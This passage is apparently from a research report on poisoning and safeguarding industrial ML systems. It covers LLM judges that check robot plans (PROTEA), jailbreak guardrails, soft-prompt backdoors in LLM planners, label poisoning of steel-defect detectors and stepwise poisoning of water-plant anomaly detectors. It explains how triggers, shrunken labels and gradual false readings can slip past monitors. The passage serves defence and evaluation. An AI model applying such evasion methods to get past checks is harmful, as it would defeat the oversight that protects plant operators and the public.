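Several of the same Binghamton researchers then built a defence that examines the plan rather than looking for the trigger. In *PROTEA* (2026), Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues use a second language model as a judge. The software first removes objects unrelated to the plan from the scene description. The judge then receives one step at a time, along with the current state of the remaining objects and the steps already taken, and labels the step "malicious" or "not malicious". The robot stops if a step is labelled malicious; otherwise, another call to a language model updates the scene description.

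The updates are meant to catch harm that no single step reveals. Pouring detergent into a glass and pouring the contents of a glass into a coffee maker may each be harmless. The judge can detect the danger of doing one after the other only if the record shows that the glass now contains detergent.

To test the method, Altaweel and colleagues took 750 ordinary household plans and wrote 91 harmful behaviours to insert into them. In the hardest cases, they scattered the harmful steps among at least five harmless ones. The full collection contains 1,438 plans, according to the *PROTEA* project page. The table compares the step-by-step method with a simpler one in which the judge reads the whole plan once. The shares of harmless plans flagged are estimates calculated from the paper's precision and recall figures, assuming that the 750 original plans are the harmless ones.

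| Judge model | Harmful plans caught, whole plan at once | Harmful plans caught, step by step | Harmless plans flagged, whole plan at once | Harmless plans flagged, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | about 9% | about 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | about 3% | about 26% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | about 7% | about 39% |

For these three models, checking every step caught no more harmful plans but raised many more false alarms. Between 19% and 31% of the alarms were false. Judging one action at a time led the models to flag harmless actions, such as approaching a bin or switching on one light after switching off another.

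Step-by-step checking helped three weaker judges more. When they read the whole plan at once, Llama-3.3-70B caught 78.7% of harmful plans, Mixtral-8x22B 53.2% and Phi-4 50.7%. Altaweel and colleagues report that checking step by step raised these shares substantially, even for the hardest plans. All six judges date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models may do better with either method.

Step-by-step checking also takes time. Averaged over 18 plans, a complete check took about 25 seconds with GPT-4o-mini and 204 seconds with Grok-3-mini, or roughly 2 to 18 seconds per step. Each check needed 22 or 23 calls to the language model on average. A household robot could perhaps check the next step while carrying out the current one. A factory that repeats one sequence thousands of times could check the plan once and store it, but every new instruction would need a new check.

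Other guardrails have similar drawbacks. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compares defences against jailbreaks, which are instructions worded to get around a model's safety training. Llama Guard, a language model that screens text for harmful content, wrongly flagged 18.4% of safe tasks when it examined the plan but only 2.7% when it worked at the earlier perception stage, probably because action verbs in a detailed plan look riskier out of context. Showing another guardrail the robot's camera image reduced its false alarms on plans from 26.8% to 18.1%, but the image also made the warning signs harder to detect and let more attacks through. The slowest guardrail made safe tasks take about 20 times as long.

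### Whether the judge can share the planner's weakness

PROTEA depends on a sound judge, which Altaweel and colleagues assume by listing "a trusted LLM" among the things the defence has access to. They did not test a poisoned judge, and they created the harmful plans by inserting behaviours themselves rather than by using a planner corrupted by MuTRAP. The results show how well a sound judge recognises harmful household plans, but not whether the judge would resist an attack on itself.

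MuTRAP's backdoor would probably not affect the judge. The backdoor is in the soft prompt, so even the same large model could act as judge if it ran without that soft prompt. According to the prompts on the project page, the step-by-step judge also never receives the user's instruction, so the trigger word would not reach it. A backdoor in the large model itself would be more dangerous, because it could affect both the planner and the judge if they were built on that model.

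Because the instruction is hidden from the judge, the judge can check whether a step is harmful but not whether anyone requested it. Obidov and colleagues' attack makes the robot stop, which looks safe in almost any scene, so the judge might well approve the stop. In a factory, an attacker's whole aim can be to cause an unwanted stop or a wrong part.

Xie and Wei-Kocsis's checking model compares the command with the instruction. It cut their attack's success rate from 83% to 20%, but raised the delay between instruction and movement from under a second to 8 or 9 seconds. The checker, Llama-3-8B, is closely related to two of the four models they attacked, so an unpoisoned model may still be useful for checking a poisoned one that is closely related to it. However, the success rates are averages across all four models, so they don't show whether the checker missed more attacks on the two related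 models.

Even sound models can share weaknesses. All six of PROTEA's judges were worst at recognising the loss of valuable objects, such as keys or a phone thrown in the bin. An attacker who knew this could choose that kind of harm. Using a different company's model as judge might reduce the overlap, but PROTEA did not compare judges related to the planner with unrelated ones. An error in the scene description can also mislead both the planner and the judge if they both rely on it.

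Checking a plan against formal rules reduces reliance on a model's judgement. An engineer can write a rule about the order of events, such as "the clamp must close before the drill starts", in temporal logic, a mathematical language for such rules. Software then steps through the plan and rejects it if it breaks the rule. *Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems* (2026) proposes checking factory plans this way and returning the results to the planner so that it can fix any plan that fails.

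Altaweel and colleagues object that such rules take expert knowledge to write and seldom carry over to new settings. This is a serious problem in a home, where a robot may encounter almost any object, but less so in a factory cell with a known set of parts and a prescribed sequence.

Some rule-based systems still use a language model to write the rules. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) describes RoboGuard, which uses a language model to turn general safety rules into temporal logic for the current scene, then automatically checks the robot's plan against the resulting rules. In tests with jailbreaks, it reduced the execution of unsafe plans from 92% to below 2.5%. But if the model that writes the rules is poisoned, it could leave out a rule needed to block an unsafe plan. Rules written by the cell's engineers avoid that risk, as do speed and force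 limits that work independently of the planner.

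## False labels in steel defect inspection

Corrupted data can also do damage when the model doesn't move any machinery. Steel mills photograph strip, the long sheet that comes off the rolls, and use inspection models to find scratches, cracks and other flaws in the photographs. The results help a mill decide whether to ship a coil, repair it or hold it back. Someone who can make the model misjudge flaws could get bad steel shipped or good steel rejected.

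### How a detector learns from labelled boxes

Many inspection models are object detectors, which draw a rectangle called a bounding box around each object they find and assign the object to a class. Engineers train them on labelled images. Each label gives a class, such as "scratch", and four numbers for the position and size of the box.

In a detector, the error that training reduces typically has one part for the class and one for the box, as *DETOUR* (2026), a paper on backdoors in object detectors, explains:

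$$\ell = \ell_{\text{class}}(\hat{c},\, c) + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{box}}(\hat{b},\, b)$$

Here c and b are the class and box in the label, the symbols with hats are the model's predictions, and λ sets how much box errors count. Both parts compare the prediction with the label, so a model that reproduces a wrong label perfectly has an error of zero.

To test a detector, engineers compare its predicted boxes with labelled ones using intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that don't overlap score 0. A common test accepts a prediction if the class is right and the IoU is at least 0.5. Majerník, Ufitikirezi and colleagues (2026) scored five detectors on metal defects at this threshold and with a stricter measure that averages the results for thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

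### From a box to a decision about a coil

*Surface Defect Detection Using YOLO Network* describes a detector that finds six kinds of defect and gives each defect's size and location through the coordinates of its bounding box.

Mazur and colleagues (2016), in the journal *Frattura ed Integrità Strutturale*, describe how one steelmaker used defect data. Software gave each defect a criticality code from 0 to 7, based on its type, location and size and the steel grade. The code reflected the risk that the strip would tear at the defect and force an emergency stop in the next mill. Depending on the code, staff could cut the defect out, roll that stretch more slowly or send the coil elsewhere. Over five months in 2009, quality experts used the inspection system to withhold 112 coils of one steel grade from a European customer, or 3.0% of the amount shipped.

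Other mills have automated more of the decision. Peintinger, Lücking and Jannasch describe software, first installed at three sites in 2005, that applies stored rules to inspection data and recommends whether to ship, block, repair or re-route a coil. According to *Automatic Online Coil Grading*, inspectors no longer need to deal with the obvious cases. But if a large defect is recorded as small, the coil could look like an obvious case, and an inspector might not check it.

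### The comparison of altered images and altered labels

*Poisoning Object Detection Models for Surface Defect Inspection in Steel Manufacturing* compares two ways of corrupting a defect detection model, poisoning the images and poisoning the labels. Researchers from institutions including the Norwegian University of Science and Technology and the Finnish research centre VTT presented it at the IEEE Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Granada in May 2026. They trained a popular object detector on an industrial dataset of steel images and tried to make it misjudge how critical a defect was, estimate its size wrongly or miss it.

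False labels in less than 12% of the training data could cause significant errors in defect size and criticality. Altered images had little effect on accuracy, even when the team poisoned more than half of the samples in a class. The reported result for labels doesn't cover the third aim, making the detector miss defects, so it is weak evidence about how easily false labels would do that.

The two percentages are also shares of different totals. In a dataset with six classes of equal size, half of one class is about 8% of all samples, and 12% of all samples would be 72% of one class if an attacker put all the false labels in that class. The gap between the two methods therefore depends on how the team distributed the false labels.

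### Why labels may matter more than pixels

The training formula may explain this. A false label changes the target, so every falsely labelled example trains the model towards the attacker's answer. If an attacker alters a picture of a scratch but leaves its label alone, the model still learns to answer "scratch" and to draw a box of the right size. The alteration does harm only if the model comes to rely on it, and the model still learns what a scratch looks like from the unaltered pictures.

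Altered images may be more dangerous when they carry a trigger. *Attacking by Aligning* (2023) describes backdoor attacks on object detectors that change only the training images. The attacks aim to make the detector miss a real object, or report one that isn't there, when the trigger is in view. The French research institute CEA-List (2026) tested a poisoned model for finding defects in infrastructure and other structures. The attack succeeded in over 80% of physical trials in which researchers placed a trigger object on the structure, yet the model behaved normally on standard data. The steel result therefore doesn't justify accepting images from unknown sources without checking them.

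False labels do much less harm when they are random. In *Unification of Closed-Open Industrial Detection Scenarios* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues describe a collection of over a million industrial defect samples. When they put random errors into 5% of the labels, their detector's average precision, a score from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.006. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) points out that an attacker can do more damage by choosing which labels to change.

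A simple calculation shows why the choice matters. Suppose all the defects in a class look alike and measure 10 mm, and an attacker relabels a share p of them as 8 mm. If training minimises the squared error, the best prediction in millimetres is

$$10(1-p) + 8p = 10 - 2p$$

With false labels spread evenly over all classes, p is 12% and the model predicts 9.76 mm. With the same number of false labels concentrated in one of six equal classes, p is 72% in that class and the prediction falls to 8.56 mm. If the error instead grows in proportion to the distance, the best prediction stays at 10 mm while fewer than half of the labels are false and drops to 8 mm once more than half are. Real defects vary in size and detectors often use more complicated box errors, but an attacker who targets one class would still need fewer false labels to shift its predictions than one who spreads them evenly.

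### A box that passes the test but gives the wrong size

Now suppose a defect measures 10 mm by 10 mm, and someone shrinks its box to 80% of its width and height. The smaller box lies inside the true one, so their overlap is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{8 \times 8}{10 \times 10} = 0.64$$

This passes the usual 0.5 test, but the label now records a 10 mm defect as 8 mm. A mill that rejects defects of 9 mm or more would accept this one.

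The stricter measure reveals the problem if the test labels are correct. It normally averages the scores at ten overlap thresholds (0.50, 0.55 and so on up to 0.95), and an overlap of 0.64 passes only the first three. A detector that found every defect but shrank every box in this way would score 100% at the 0.5 threshold and 30% on the stricter measure. If the same person had also shrunk the boxes in the test set, the detector would score 100% on both.

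Long, thin defects leave even more room for error. Someone could shorten the box around a 100 mm scratch to 51 mm without changing its width, and the overlap would still be 0.51. *ShrinkBox* (2025) applies a similar idea to driver-assistance systems by resizing training boxes so that cars marked with a trigger seem 5 metres farther away than they are.

*AutoDetect* (2025) points out that extensive testing would reveal a detector that failed completely on one class. But a detector that finds a defect and classifies it correctly could pass even if it underestimates the defect's size by 2 mm.

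### Who can alter the labels

*Development of Automatic Steel Surface Inspection System toward Digital Transformation* (Konno, Shiibara et al., 2024) describes how Nippon Steel labels steel defects. Experienced inspectors look at images collected during production and give each defect a name and a severity. Engineers then run the trained system, collect the cases it got wrong, add the correct labels and retrain it until it reaches the target accuracy.

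Someone could alter labels at each of these steps. An inspector could understate a defect's severity, and the person who corrects the model's mistakes could replace a right answer with a wrong one. The second change might attract little attention, since that person is expected to overrule the model.

Nippon Steel had about 100 inspection systems in 2023. It pools labels from its plants across Japan to train shared deep-learning models, after standardising the defect types and labelling rules. A false label from one plant could therefore affect inspections at the others, although it would make up a smaller share of the pooled data than of that plant's own data. Engineers in Japan maintain the systems at overseas plants over a virtual private network. An intruder with a stolen account might be able to change the labels, depending on the account's permissions. Konno and colleagues report no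 such tampering.

An outside labelling contractor could also change labels without altering the images. *CIS-BA* (2025), another paper on backdoors, considers this case. A customer who checked only that the images were unchanged would find nothing wrong.

An attacker could also introduce false labels through labelling software. Experts labelled only 15% of the samples in Zhang and colleagues' collection. Two detectors helped label the rest, and experts reviewed the results and corrected some of them. Someone who corrupted the software could alter thousands of labels at once, and a reviewer would have to notice the pattern to catch it.

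### Double labelling and other checks

In double labelling, two people label the same image independently and someone investigates any disagreements. In *ENIGMA-360* (2026), a dataset of industrial video, boxes drawn by independent annotators had an average overlap of 0.88. An average of 0.80 to 0.85 is typical of datasets with many labelled objects per image. An overlap of 0.64 for a single box would be noticeably low by either standard.

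One such disagreement proves little because the edges of a defect can be unclear. Experts may agree that a defect exists and where it is but draw its boundary differently, according to *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* (Szklarzewski, George and colleagues, 2026). The direction of the differences is more informative, because honest labellers make some boxes larger and others smaller, while this attacker makes them all smaller. If honest length measurements typically differ by 10% either way, the average over 100 defects has a margin of only about 2%, so a consistent reduction of 20%, or even 5%, would be obvious. A labeller who habitually draws tight boxes would produce the same pattern, so the comparison can find a biased source but can't prove intent.

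A mill can check for false labels by relabelling a random sample instead of the whole dataset. If 12% of the labels are false, a random sample of 30 has about a 98% chance of containing at least one. If only 1% are false, the mill needs a sample of about 300 for a 95% chance. Comparing the results by labeller, date and defect class would help to distinguish a concentrated attack from scattered mistakes.

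Some false labels are harder than others to tell from honest mistakes. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four widely used collections of street scenes and everyday photographs. In three of them, the original labels missed 11% to 19% of the visible objects, and 1% to 4% of the classes checked were wrong. If steel datasets have similar faults, an attacker could pass off a deleted box as an honest mistake more easily than a changed class.

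A second labeller shouldn't see the first label. Penquitt and colleagues found that showing annotators a suggested class made them 16.8 percentage points more likely to choose it for kitchen objects, although they found no such effect in one set of street scenes. An inspector who is only asked to approve existing steel labels might accept a false severity label for the same reason.

Thorough checking is difficult in steel production. A strip of tinplate may be 15 km long and pass the cameras at up to 54 km/h, producing as many as 200,000 detections, according to Automation.com's *Evaluation of the Classification Performance of Surface Inspection Systems* (2023). Nobody can establish the true class of every detection, and mills can't set samples aside to compare later. The German engineering association VDI (2024) published a guideline for evaluating classification under these conditions.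 A mill worried that the boxes drawn around defects have been shrunk would also need to check the boxes' sizes.

Measuring the steel itself is a stronger check than relabelling, because the same picture may mislead two labellers. Mazur and colleagues describe a 2004 acceptance test in which experts examined selected coils by hand and recorded each defect's position, dimensions and class. They then calculated the share of these defects that the system had detected and the share of the detected defects that it had classified correctly. Neither figure accounts for size, so shrunken boxes could have left both unchanged. Comparing the experts' measurements with the system's would have exposed the shrunken boxes, as well as size errors from other causes, such as a change in image resizing. The test also used only coils on which the system had already detected defects, so it excluded any coil on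 which the system had missed every defect.

Software can help decide which labels to check first. *Confident Learning for Object Detection under Model Constraints* (2026) tests a method on farm images with deliberately added label errors. The method usually recognised more than 90% of missing and spurious boxes, but was less reliable for boxes in the wrong place. Methods of this kind do worse on real mistakes. In Penquitt and colleagues' tests, ranking a detector's unmatched detections by its confidence worked best. On one dataset of everyday photographs, this found 51% of the label errors, and 38% of its alarms were correct. A tool that treats any overlap above 0.5 as agreement would not flag the shrunken box.

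Szklarzewski and colleagues used disagreement between models and labels in another way. They trained 19 anomaly detectors, models that learn what normal examples look like, on images of metal parts that inspectors had accepted. A defective part among these images can teach a model to accept defects, so the team marked a training image for expert review if at least six of the models flagged it as abnormal. The experts still had to make the final decision, because the models had learned from the same questionable images.

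The checks must also cover the labels used in training, because someone with access to the database can change a 10 mm box to 8 mm after two inspectors have agreed on it.

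## Attack records mistaken for normal operation

A plant usually has months of records of normal operation but few of attacks or breakdowns, so engineers train anomaly detectors on the normal records alone. This assumes that every training record is normal. If the records include an attack, the detector may learn to accept it.

### How a detector learns what is normal

The training records usually come from a historian, a server that stores a plant's sensor readings and the states of its pumps, valves and motors. Each record is a list of numbers for one moment. The detector gives every new record x a score s(x) for how far it departs from the training records, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold τ:

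$$s(x) > \tau$$

Some detectors measure a record's distance to similar training records. Others use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a record into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. A large reconstruction error means the record is unlike the training data.

Much of the research uses recordings from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant in Singapore with 51 sensors and actuators. iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* describes seven days of normal operation followed by four days of attacks. In one type of attack, a sensor falsely reports a low water level, so the controller keeps filling a full tank.

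### How attack records get into the archive

*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways attack records can end up among the normal ones. Someone may leave an attack unlabelled, mark the wrong time window as an attack, or merge two exports carelessly. An intruder with access to the historian can also change stored readings without changing the number of records.

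Such errors occur even in SWaT, a dataset made for research. The first version of its "normal" file began with 30 minutes of data recorded while the plant was emptying a tank. iTrust later removed this data. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) reports an attack whose start and end times matched no event on the official list.

According to *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021), SWaT's attack labels start when an attack was launched, not when the plant's behaviour changed, and a plant may remain unstable after an attack ends. An engineer who treats all data outside the labelled attack window as normal operation would therefore include the recovery period, even if the attack times are accurate.

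### Eleven detectors trained on contaminated records

Ozbek and colleagues trained 11 detectors on SWaT records that they had contaminated in three ways:

- In random injection, they added randomly chosen attack records to the normal training data.
- In similarity-targeted injection, they added the attack records closest to the average normal record.
- In feature-noise injection, they added small random errors to some of the normal records.

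For each method, the team added attack records equal to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the number of normal records. For most detectors, 1% meant adding about 2,770 attack records to 277,000 normal ones. The team repeated every test with three random seeds and left the validation and test data uncontaminated.

The table shows each detector's results with clean training data and its largest loss of F1 in any of the 12 contaminated conditions.

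| Detector | What it measures | F1, clean data | Attack records missed, clean data | Largest loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-AE | Error in reconstructing 30 consecutive records | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 |
| LOF | Density of training records nearby, compared with that around its neighbours | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 |
| ABOD | Spread of the angles to nearby training records | 0.874 | 20% | 0.674 |
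| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing a single record | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 |
| KNN | Distance to the fifth-nearest training record | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 |
| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary around the training records | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 |
| PCA | Error after reducing a record to the main patterns of variation | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 |
| HBOS | Rarity of each reading taken separately | 0.771 | 34% | 0.007 |
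| CBLOF | Distance to large clusters of training records | 0.754 | 39% | 0.182 |
| Isolation Forest | Number of random splits needed to separate a record from the rest | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 |
| MCD | Distance from the centre of the data, ignoring extreme records | 0.726 | 32% | 0.126 |

The five detectors that performed best on clean data lost the most F1. Random injection of 1% cut ABOD's F1 from 0.874 to 0.305, KNN's from 0.848 to 0.335, LOF's from 0.876 to 0.398 and LSTM-AE's from 0.881 to 0.440. The plain autoencoder's F1 declined more gradually, to about 0.566 at 10%. PCA, the one-class SVM, HBOS and Isolation Forest each lost at most 0.068 in any condition.

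About 12% of the test records were attacks, so a detector that flagged every record as an attack would have an F1 of about 0.22. LOF, ABOD and KNN did no better than this in their worst conditions, scoring between 0.20 and 0.22.

Similarity-targeted injection often did less harm at lower rates, but the harm became severe for LOF, ABOD and KNN at 10%. The size of the attack pool may explain this, because at 10% the team needed about 27,700 of the roughly 38,200 available attack records. The "closest" records therefore made up almost three quarters of the pool, so the targeting was no longer very selective.

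Feature noise had little effect, but the noise was weak. Its typical size was 15% of each reading's normal spread, so an altered record stayed close to its original values. Ozbek and colleagues caution that the result doesn't cover errors that all point in one direction, persist over time or affect several sensors together.

### Why five attack records can be enough

KNN is the easiest of these detectors to follow by hand. Its score is the distance from a new record x to the fifth-nearest training record:

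$$s(x) = \lVert x - x_{(5)} \rVert$$

Suppose normal records usually score about 0.05 and the threshold is 0.10. An attack produces readings at least 0.80 from every normal record, so it scores at least 0.80 and sets off the alarm.

Suppose the training data contains four records of an earlier, similar attack, each 0.03 from the new one. The fifth-nearest record is still a normal one, so the score stays at 0.80 or more. With a fifth similar attack record, the score drops to 0.03. This is lower than the scores of normal records, so lowering the threshold would flag those records before the attack.

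In this calculation, five attack records have the same effect among 500 normal records as among 50,000. SWaT stores one record per second, so five seconds of an unlabelled attack could be enough if the readings hold steady.

Duplicates can also cause detectors to mistake attacks for normal operation, such as when a faulty merge stores one attack record five times. *ADBench* (2022) compares 30 detectors on 57 datasets, including some with duplicated anomalies. *Sobolev Space Regularised Pre Density Models* (2023) reports that with six copies of each anomaly, detectors that learn without labels had a median drop of 16.43% in a score for ranking anomalies above normal records.

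The example also fits the numbers in the SWaT experiment. To save computing time, Ozbek and colleagues trained KNN on a random sample of 50,000 records. If they drew the sample after contaminating the data, 1% injection would have left about 500 attack records in it. One of SWaT's 36 attacks lasted 598 minutes and accounts for about two thirds of all attack records, so the other 35 would have averaged about five records each in the sample.

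LOF and ABOD have a similar weakness because they also compare a record with its neighbours (20 for LOF, 10 for ABOD). Autoencoders fail differently because they have enough capacity to memorise the anomalies in their training data, as Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026) explain in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*. The networks then reconstruct similar attacks accurately, so the reconstruction error, which should set off the alarm, stays small.

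### Why other detectors changed less

Ozbek and colleagues argue that PCA, HBOS, Isolation Forest and the one-class SVM stay stable because they summarise the data as a whole. HBOS, for example, divides each sensor's range into ten intervals and counts the training records in each. With 1% contamination, a previously empty interval holds at most about 1% of the records, so a reading there still counts as rare.

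Isolation Forest builds 100 trees of random splits, each from 256 records. At 1% contamination, a tree contains two or three attack records on average, too few to form a group that takes many splits to break up. PCA finds the patterns that explain most of the variation in the data, and a small share of unusual records has limited influence on them.

Even with clean data, the four stable detectors missed between 29% and 42% of attack records, compared with 14% for LOF. Isolation Forest's performance did not drop with contamination, partly because it was already lower with clean data. Ozbek and colleagues consider PCA and the one-class SVM the best compromise in their tests because both were moderately accurate, lost little performance to contamination and trained quickly.

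PCA is not safe against every attack. Ozbek and colleagues cite research from 2009 in which specially designed data distorted PCA detectors. Their own experiment used only existing attack records and random noise, so it did not test contamination optimised against a particular detector.

### How far the results apply

For every detector except LSTM-AE, the team split the records at random, so one second of an attack could be in the training data and the next in the test data. The team tested the detectors on the same attacks it had injected into their training data, which probably makes the losses larger than they would be if the later attack were different. SWaT offers no good way to check this because its attacks were never repeated, as *SoK* (2023), a review of evaluations in industrial intrusion detection, points out.

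The training data treated as clean may also have been affected by the attacks. Ozbek and colleagues describe a pool drawn from both the normal and the attack periods. But its totals, 449,919 records of which 54,621 are attacks, are exactly those that *Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) gives for the attack period alone. If the pool came only from that four-day period, its normal records were taken between attacks, and some may show the plant recovering.

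The scores also count individual records rather than whole attacks. A detector that missed only the 598-minute attack would miss about two thirds of the attack records while catching 35 of 36 attacks. An operator may need only one alarm during an attack, so some of the contaminated detectors might still be useful.

LSTM-AE avoided the random split, but the team picked attack records individually and added them to the end of its training data, so a window of 30 records could include records from seconds that were not consecutive. It is therefore hard to tell from the detector's large loss at 1% how a real, continuous stretch of unlabelled attack would affect it.

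The losses are probably smaller than they would be in practice, because the team reset the detector's threshold after each contamination using correctly labelled validation data. A plant that has overlooked an attack in its training records may have overlooked it in its validation records too, and would then choose a threshold that lets the attack pass as normal.

SWaT also differs from a robot cell because its tanks fill slowly, while a robot arm repeats a movement every few seconds and its readings change much faster. *Robust Anomaly Detection Under Contaminated Data* covers four machine-health datasets, which are closer to factory monitoring. It found that the harm from contamination depends on how the anomalies are structured and distributed, as well as on their share of the data. The ranking of the 11 detectors could therefore differ between machines.

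A plant can try to clean its archive before training. Masakuna and colleagues train a simple autoencoder and track how closely it reconstructs each record during the early rounds of training. They remove records whose progress differs from that of most others, then train the real detector on the rest. This raised F1 by an average of 11.2% across eight models and ten datasets. Image-based defect detectors need clean data too, but *Memory-Distilled Selection for Noise-Robust Anomaly Detection* (2026) calls perfectly clean training sets impractical in industry.

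The method relies on anomalies being sparse, so thousands of nearly identical records from one long attack might form a dense group and survive the cleaning. The method can also delete records of rare but legitimate operation, such as a monthly maintenance cycle, which the detector would then flag as an attack.

### Poisoning a detector that keeps retraining

An attacker can also exploit retraining on recent records. Engineers usually keep only the records that raised no alarm, which blocks an abrupt attack but not a gradual one.

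Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tested such an attack on an autoencoder. Their attacker controls a sensor and knows everything about the detector, including when it retrains. One method starts from a normal reading and moves up to halfway towards the reading planned for the attack:

$$x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{now}} + r\,\frac{x_{\text{attack}} - x_{\text{now}}}{2}$$

The step size r starts at 1 and shrinks whenever a step would raise an alarm. Suppose the detector predicts a reading of 0.50 and allows an error of up to 0.20, and the attacker wants to report 0.86. Jumping straight to 0.86 would raise an alarm because the error is 0.36. A first step to 0.68 would not, because the error is 0.18. If retraining then moves the prediction to 0.67, the attacker can report 0.86 with an error of 0.19, which is within the tolerance.

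The first results favoured the defenders. Kravchik and Shabtai could not hide any of ten recorded SWaT attacks from the detector when the attacks were at full strength. Some false readings were far outside the normal range, including a water level 1.8 times the highest value in the training data. Weakened versions of four attacks got past the detector, but adding two related sensors to the model stopped three of them, and halving the threshold stopped the fourth. Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that such detectors "cannot easily be manipulated".

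A year later, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, reported much more success with seven of the same attacks. The stepwise method hid all seven when the autoencoder examined two records at a time, and six when it examined 10 to 30. The six included an attack on a tank's level sensor that had failed in 2020, even in weakened form, against a detector monitoring the same four signals.

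The team had changed several things at once, so the reason for the difference is uncertain. The recorded attacks contain only the false readings, so for the 2021 paper the team applied the same manipulations to recordings of normal operation, where the true readings were available. The team also scaled the data differently. Kravchik and colleagues still saw "a certain inherent robustness", because hiding an attack often took more poisoned data than there was original training data.

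Both papers used stored recordings, in which a false reading has no further consequences. In a running plant, the controller reacts to a false reading by opening or closing valves, which changes other readings and may set off the alarm. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) therefore tested attacks on a simulated chemical plant with active controllers. The attacks needed two extra models, one to predict the plant's response and one to predict whether the plant would shut down too early.

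With this help, 4 to 11 poisoned sequences were enough for each of four attacks, all of which forced the plant to shut down. Without poisoning, the detector raised 73 to 349 alerts per attack. After poisoning, it raised none for three attacks and 71 for the fourth, but those came immediately before the shutdown, too late to be a useful warning.

The poisoning still depended heavily on inside knowledge of the detector. When Kravchik and colleagues designed poisoned data for an autoencoder and used it against a differently built neural network, it failed in all 70 combinations of settings they tried. It reduced the second detector's errors, but not enough to hide the attack.

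Three countermeasures made poisoning harder with few drawbacks. On SWaT, the detection threshold could be lowered from 0.20 to 0.05 without causing false alarms. Examining up to 40 records at a time instead of one lowered the average F1 only from 0.846 to 0.824. Running two detectors side by side, one with short sequences and one with long, forced the attacker to deceive both. One attack on artificial signals then needed 62 poisoned sequences, compared with 8 and 5 for the detectors on their own.

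## An inspection model that failed when image resizing changed

A detector can also fail when all its training data is genuine and nobody has tampered with anything. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, built a simple inspection model that missed 4% of defective parts in testing. When they switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, it missed 26%. The model had relied partly on image noise, which the better method removed.

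The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an article from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work. The study's title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching people's gestures. The effect is a form of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but does not cause it. Robots can learn shortcuts too, for example from the camera angle.

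### Scoring a part by its distance from good parts

The photographs came from MVTec AD, a public collection of over 5,000 images from the machine-vision company MVTec, covering 15 categories of objects and textures. The training images show only good parts, while the test images show both good and defective parts, with every defect outlined.

Like the KNN detector that Ozbek and colleagues trained on water-plant records, the D2Neighbors model stores its training examples and scores a new one by its distance from the most similar. After shrinking each image to 224 by 224 pixels, it compares the new image x with each stored image u by squaring the difference at every pixel and adding up the results:

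$$d_j = \sum_i (x_i - u_{ji})^2$$

It then combines the distances to all N stored images into one score:

$$s(x) = -\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{-\gamma d_j}\Big)$$

The nearest images have the most influence on the score, and γ sets how quickly that influence fades with distance.

Kauffmann and colleagues studied the five categories in which D2Neighbors had an F1 score above 0.9: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. Its average was 0.92, only slightly above the 0.88 that a model would get by flagging every image in the standard test sets. By the counts in *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026), 403 of the 503 images in those sets are defective. If the team used the standard test sets, an F1 of 0.92 with 4% of defects missed implies that D2Neighbors also flagged roughly half of the good parts.

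### Tracing the score back to image noise

To find out what produced the scores, the team used layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that works backwards through a model's calculation and divides its output among the inputs. For D2Neighbors, it first divides the score among the stored images, giving the largest shares to the nearest ones, and then divides each share among the pixels in proportion to their squared differences. The resulting heatmaps showed that most of the score came from the defects, but a noticeable part came from the background.

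The team then looked at the same scores in terms of frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from gradual changes in brightness (low frequencies) to changes between neighbouring pixels (high frequencies). A calculation called the discrete cosine transform finds how strongly each pattern is present. It leaves distances unchanged, so the squared distance splits into one term per pattern:

$$\lVert x-u_j\rVert^2 = \sum_k \big(v_k\cdot(x-u_j)\big)^2$$

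Here v is a wave pattern, and each term is that pattern's contribution to the distance. The real defects appeared mostly in the middle frequencies. The high frequencies contained details such as lettering on capsules, specks on pills, stripes in wood and individual toothbrush bristles, which usually don't indicate a defect.

Faint noise can add as much to the squared distance between an image and the stored image as a visible defect does. Suppose a defect changes 500 pixels by 0.5 each, which adds 125 to the squared distance. Noise that makes all 50,176 pixels differ from the stored image by 0.05 also adds about 125. A good part then scores about 125 and a defective one about 250, so a threshold of 200 separates them.

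Suppose new software removes the noise from new images but not from the stored ones. If the noise was equally strong and unrelated in the two images, its contribution to the score falls by half, to about 63. The defective part now scores 188 and passes inspection, although the defect is as visible as before.

### The change of resizing method

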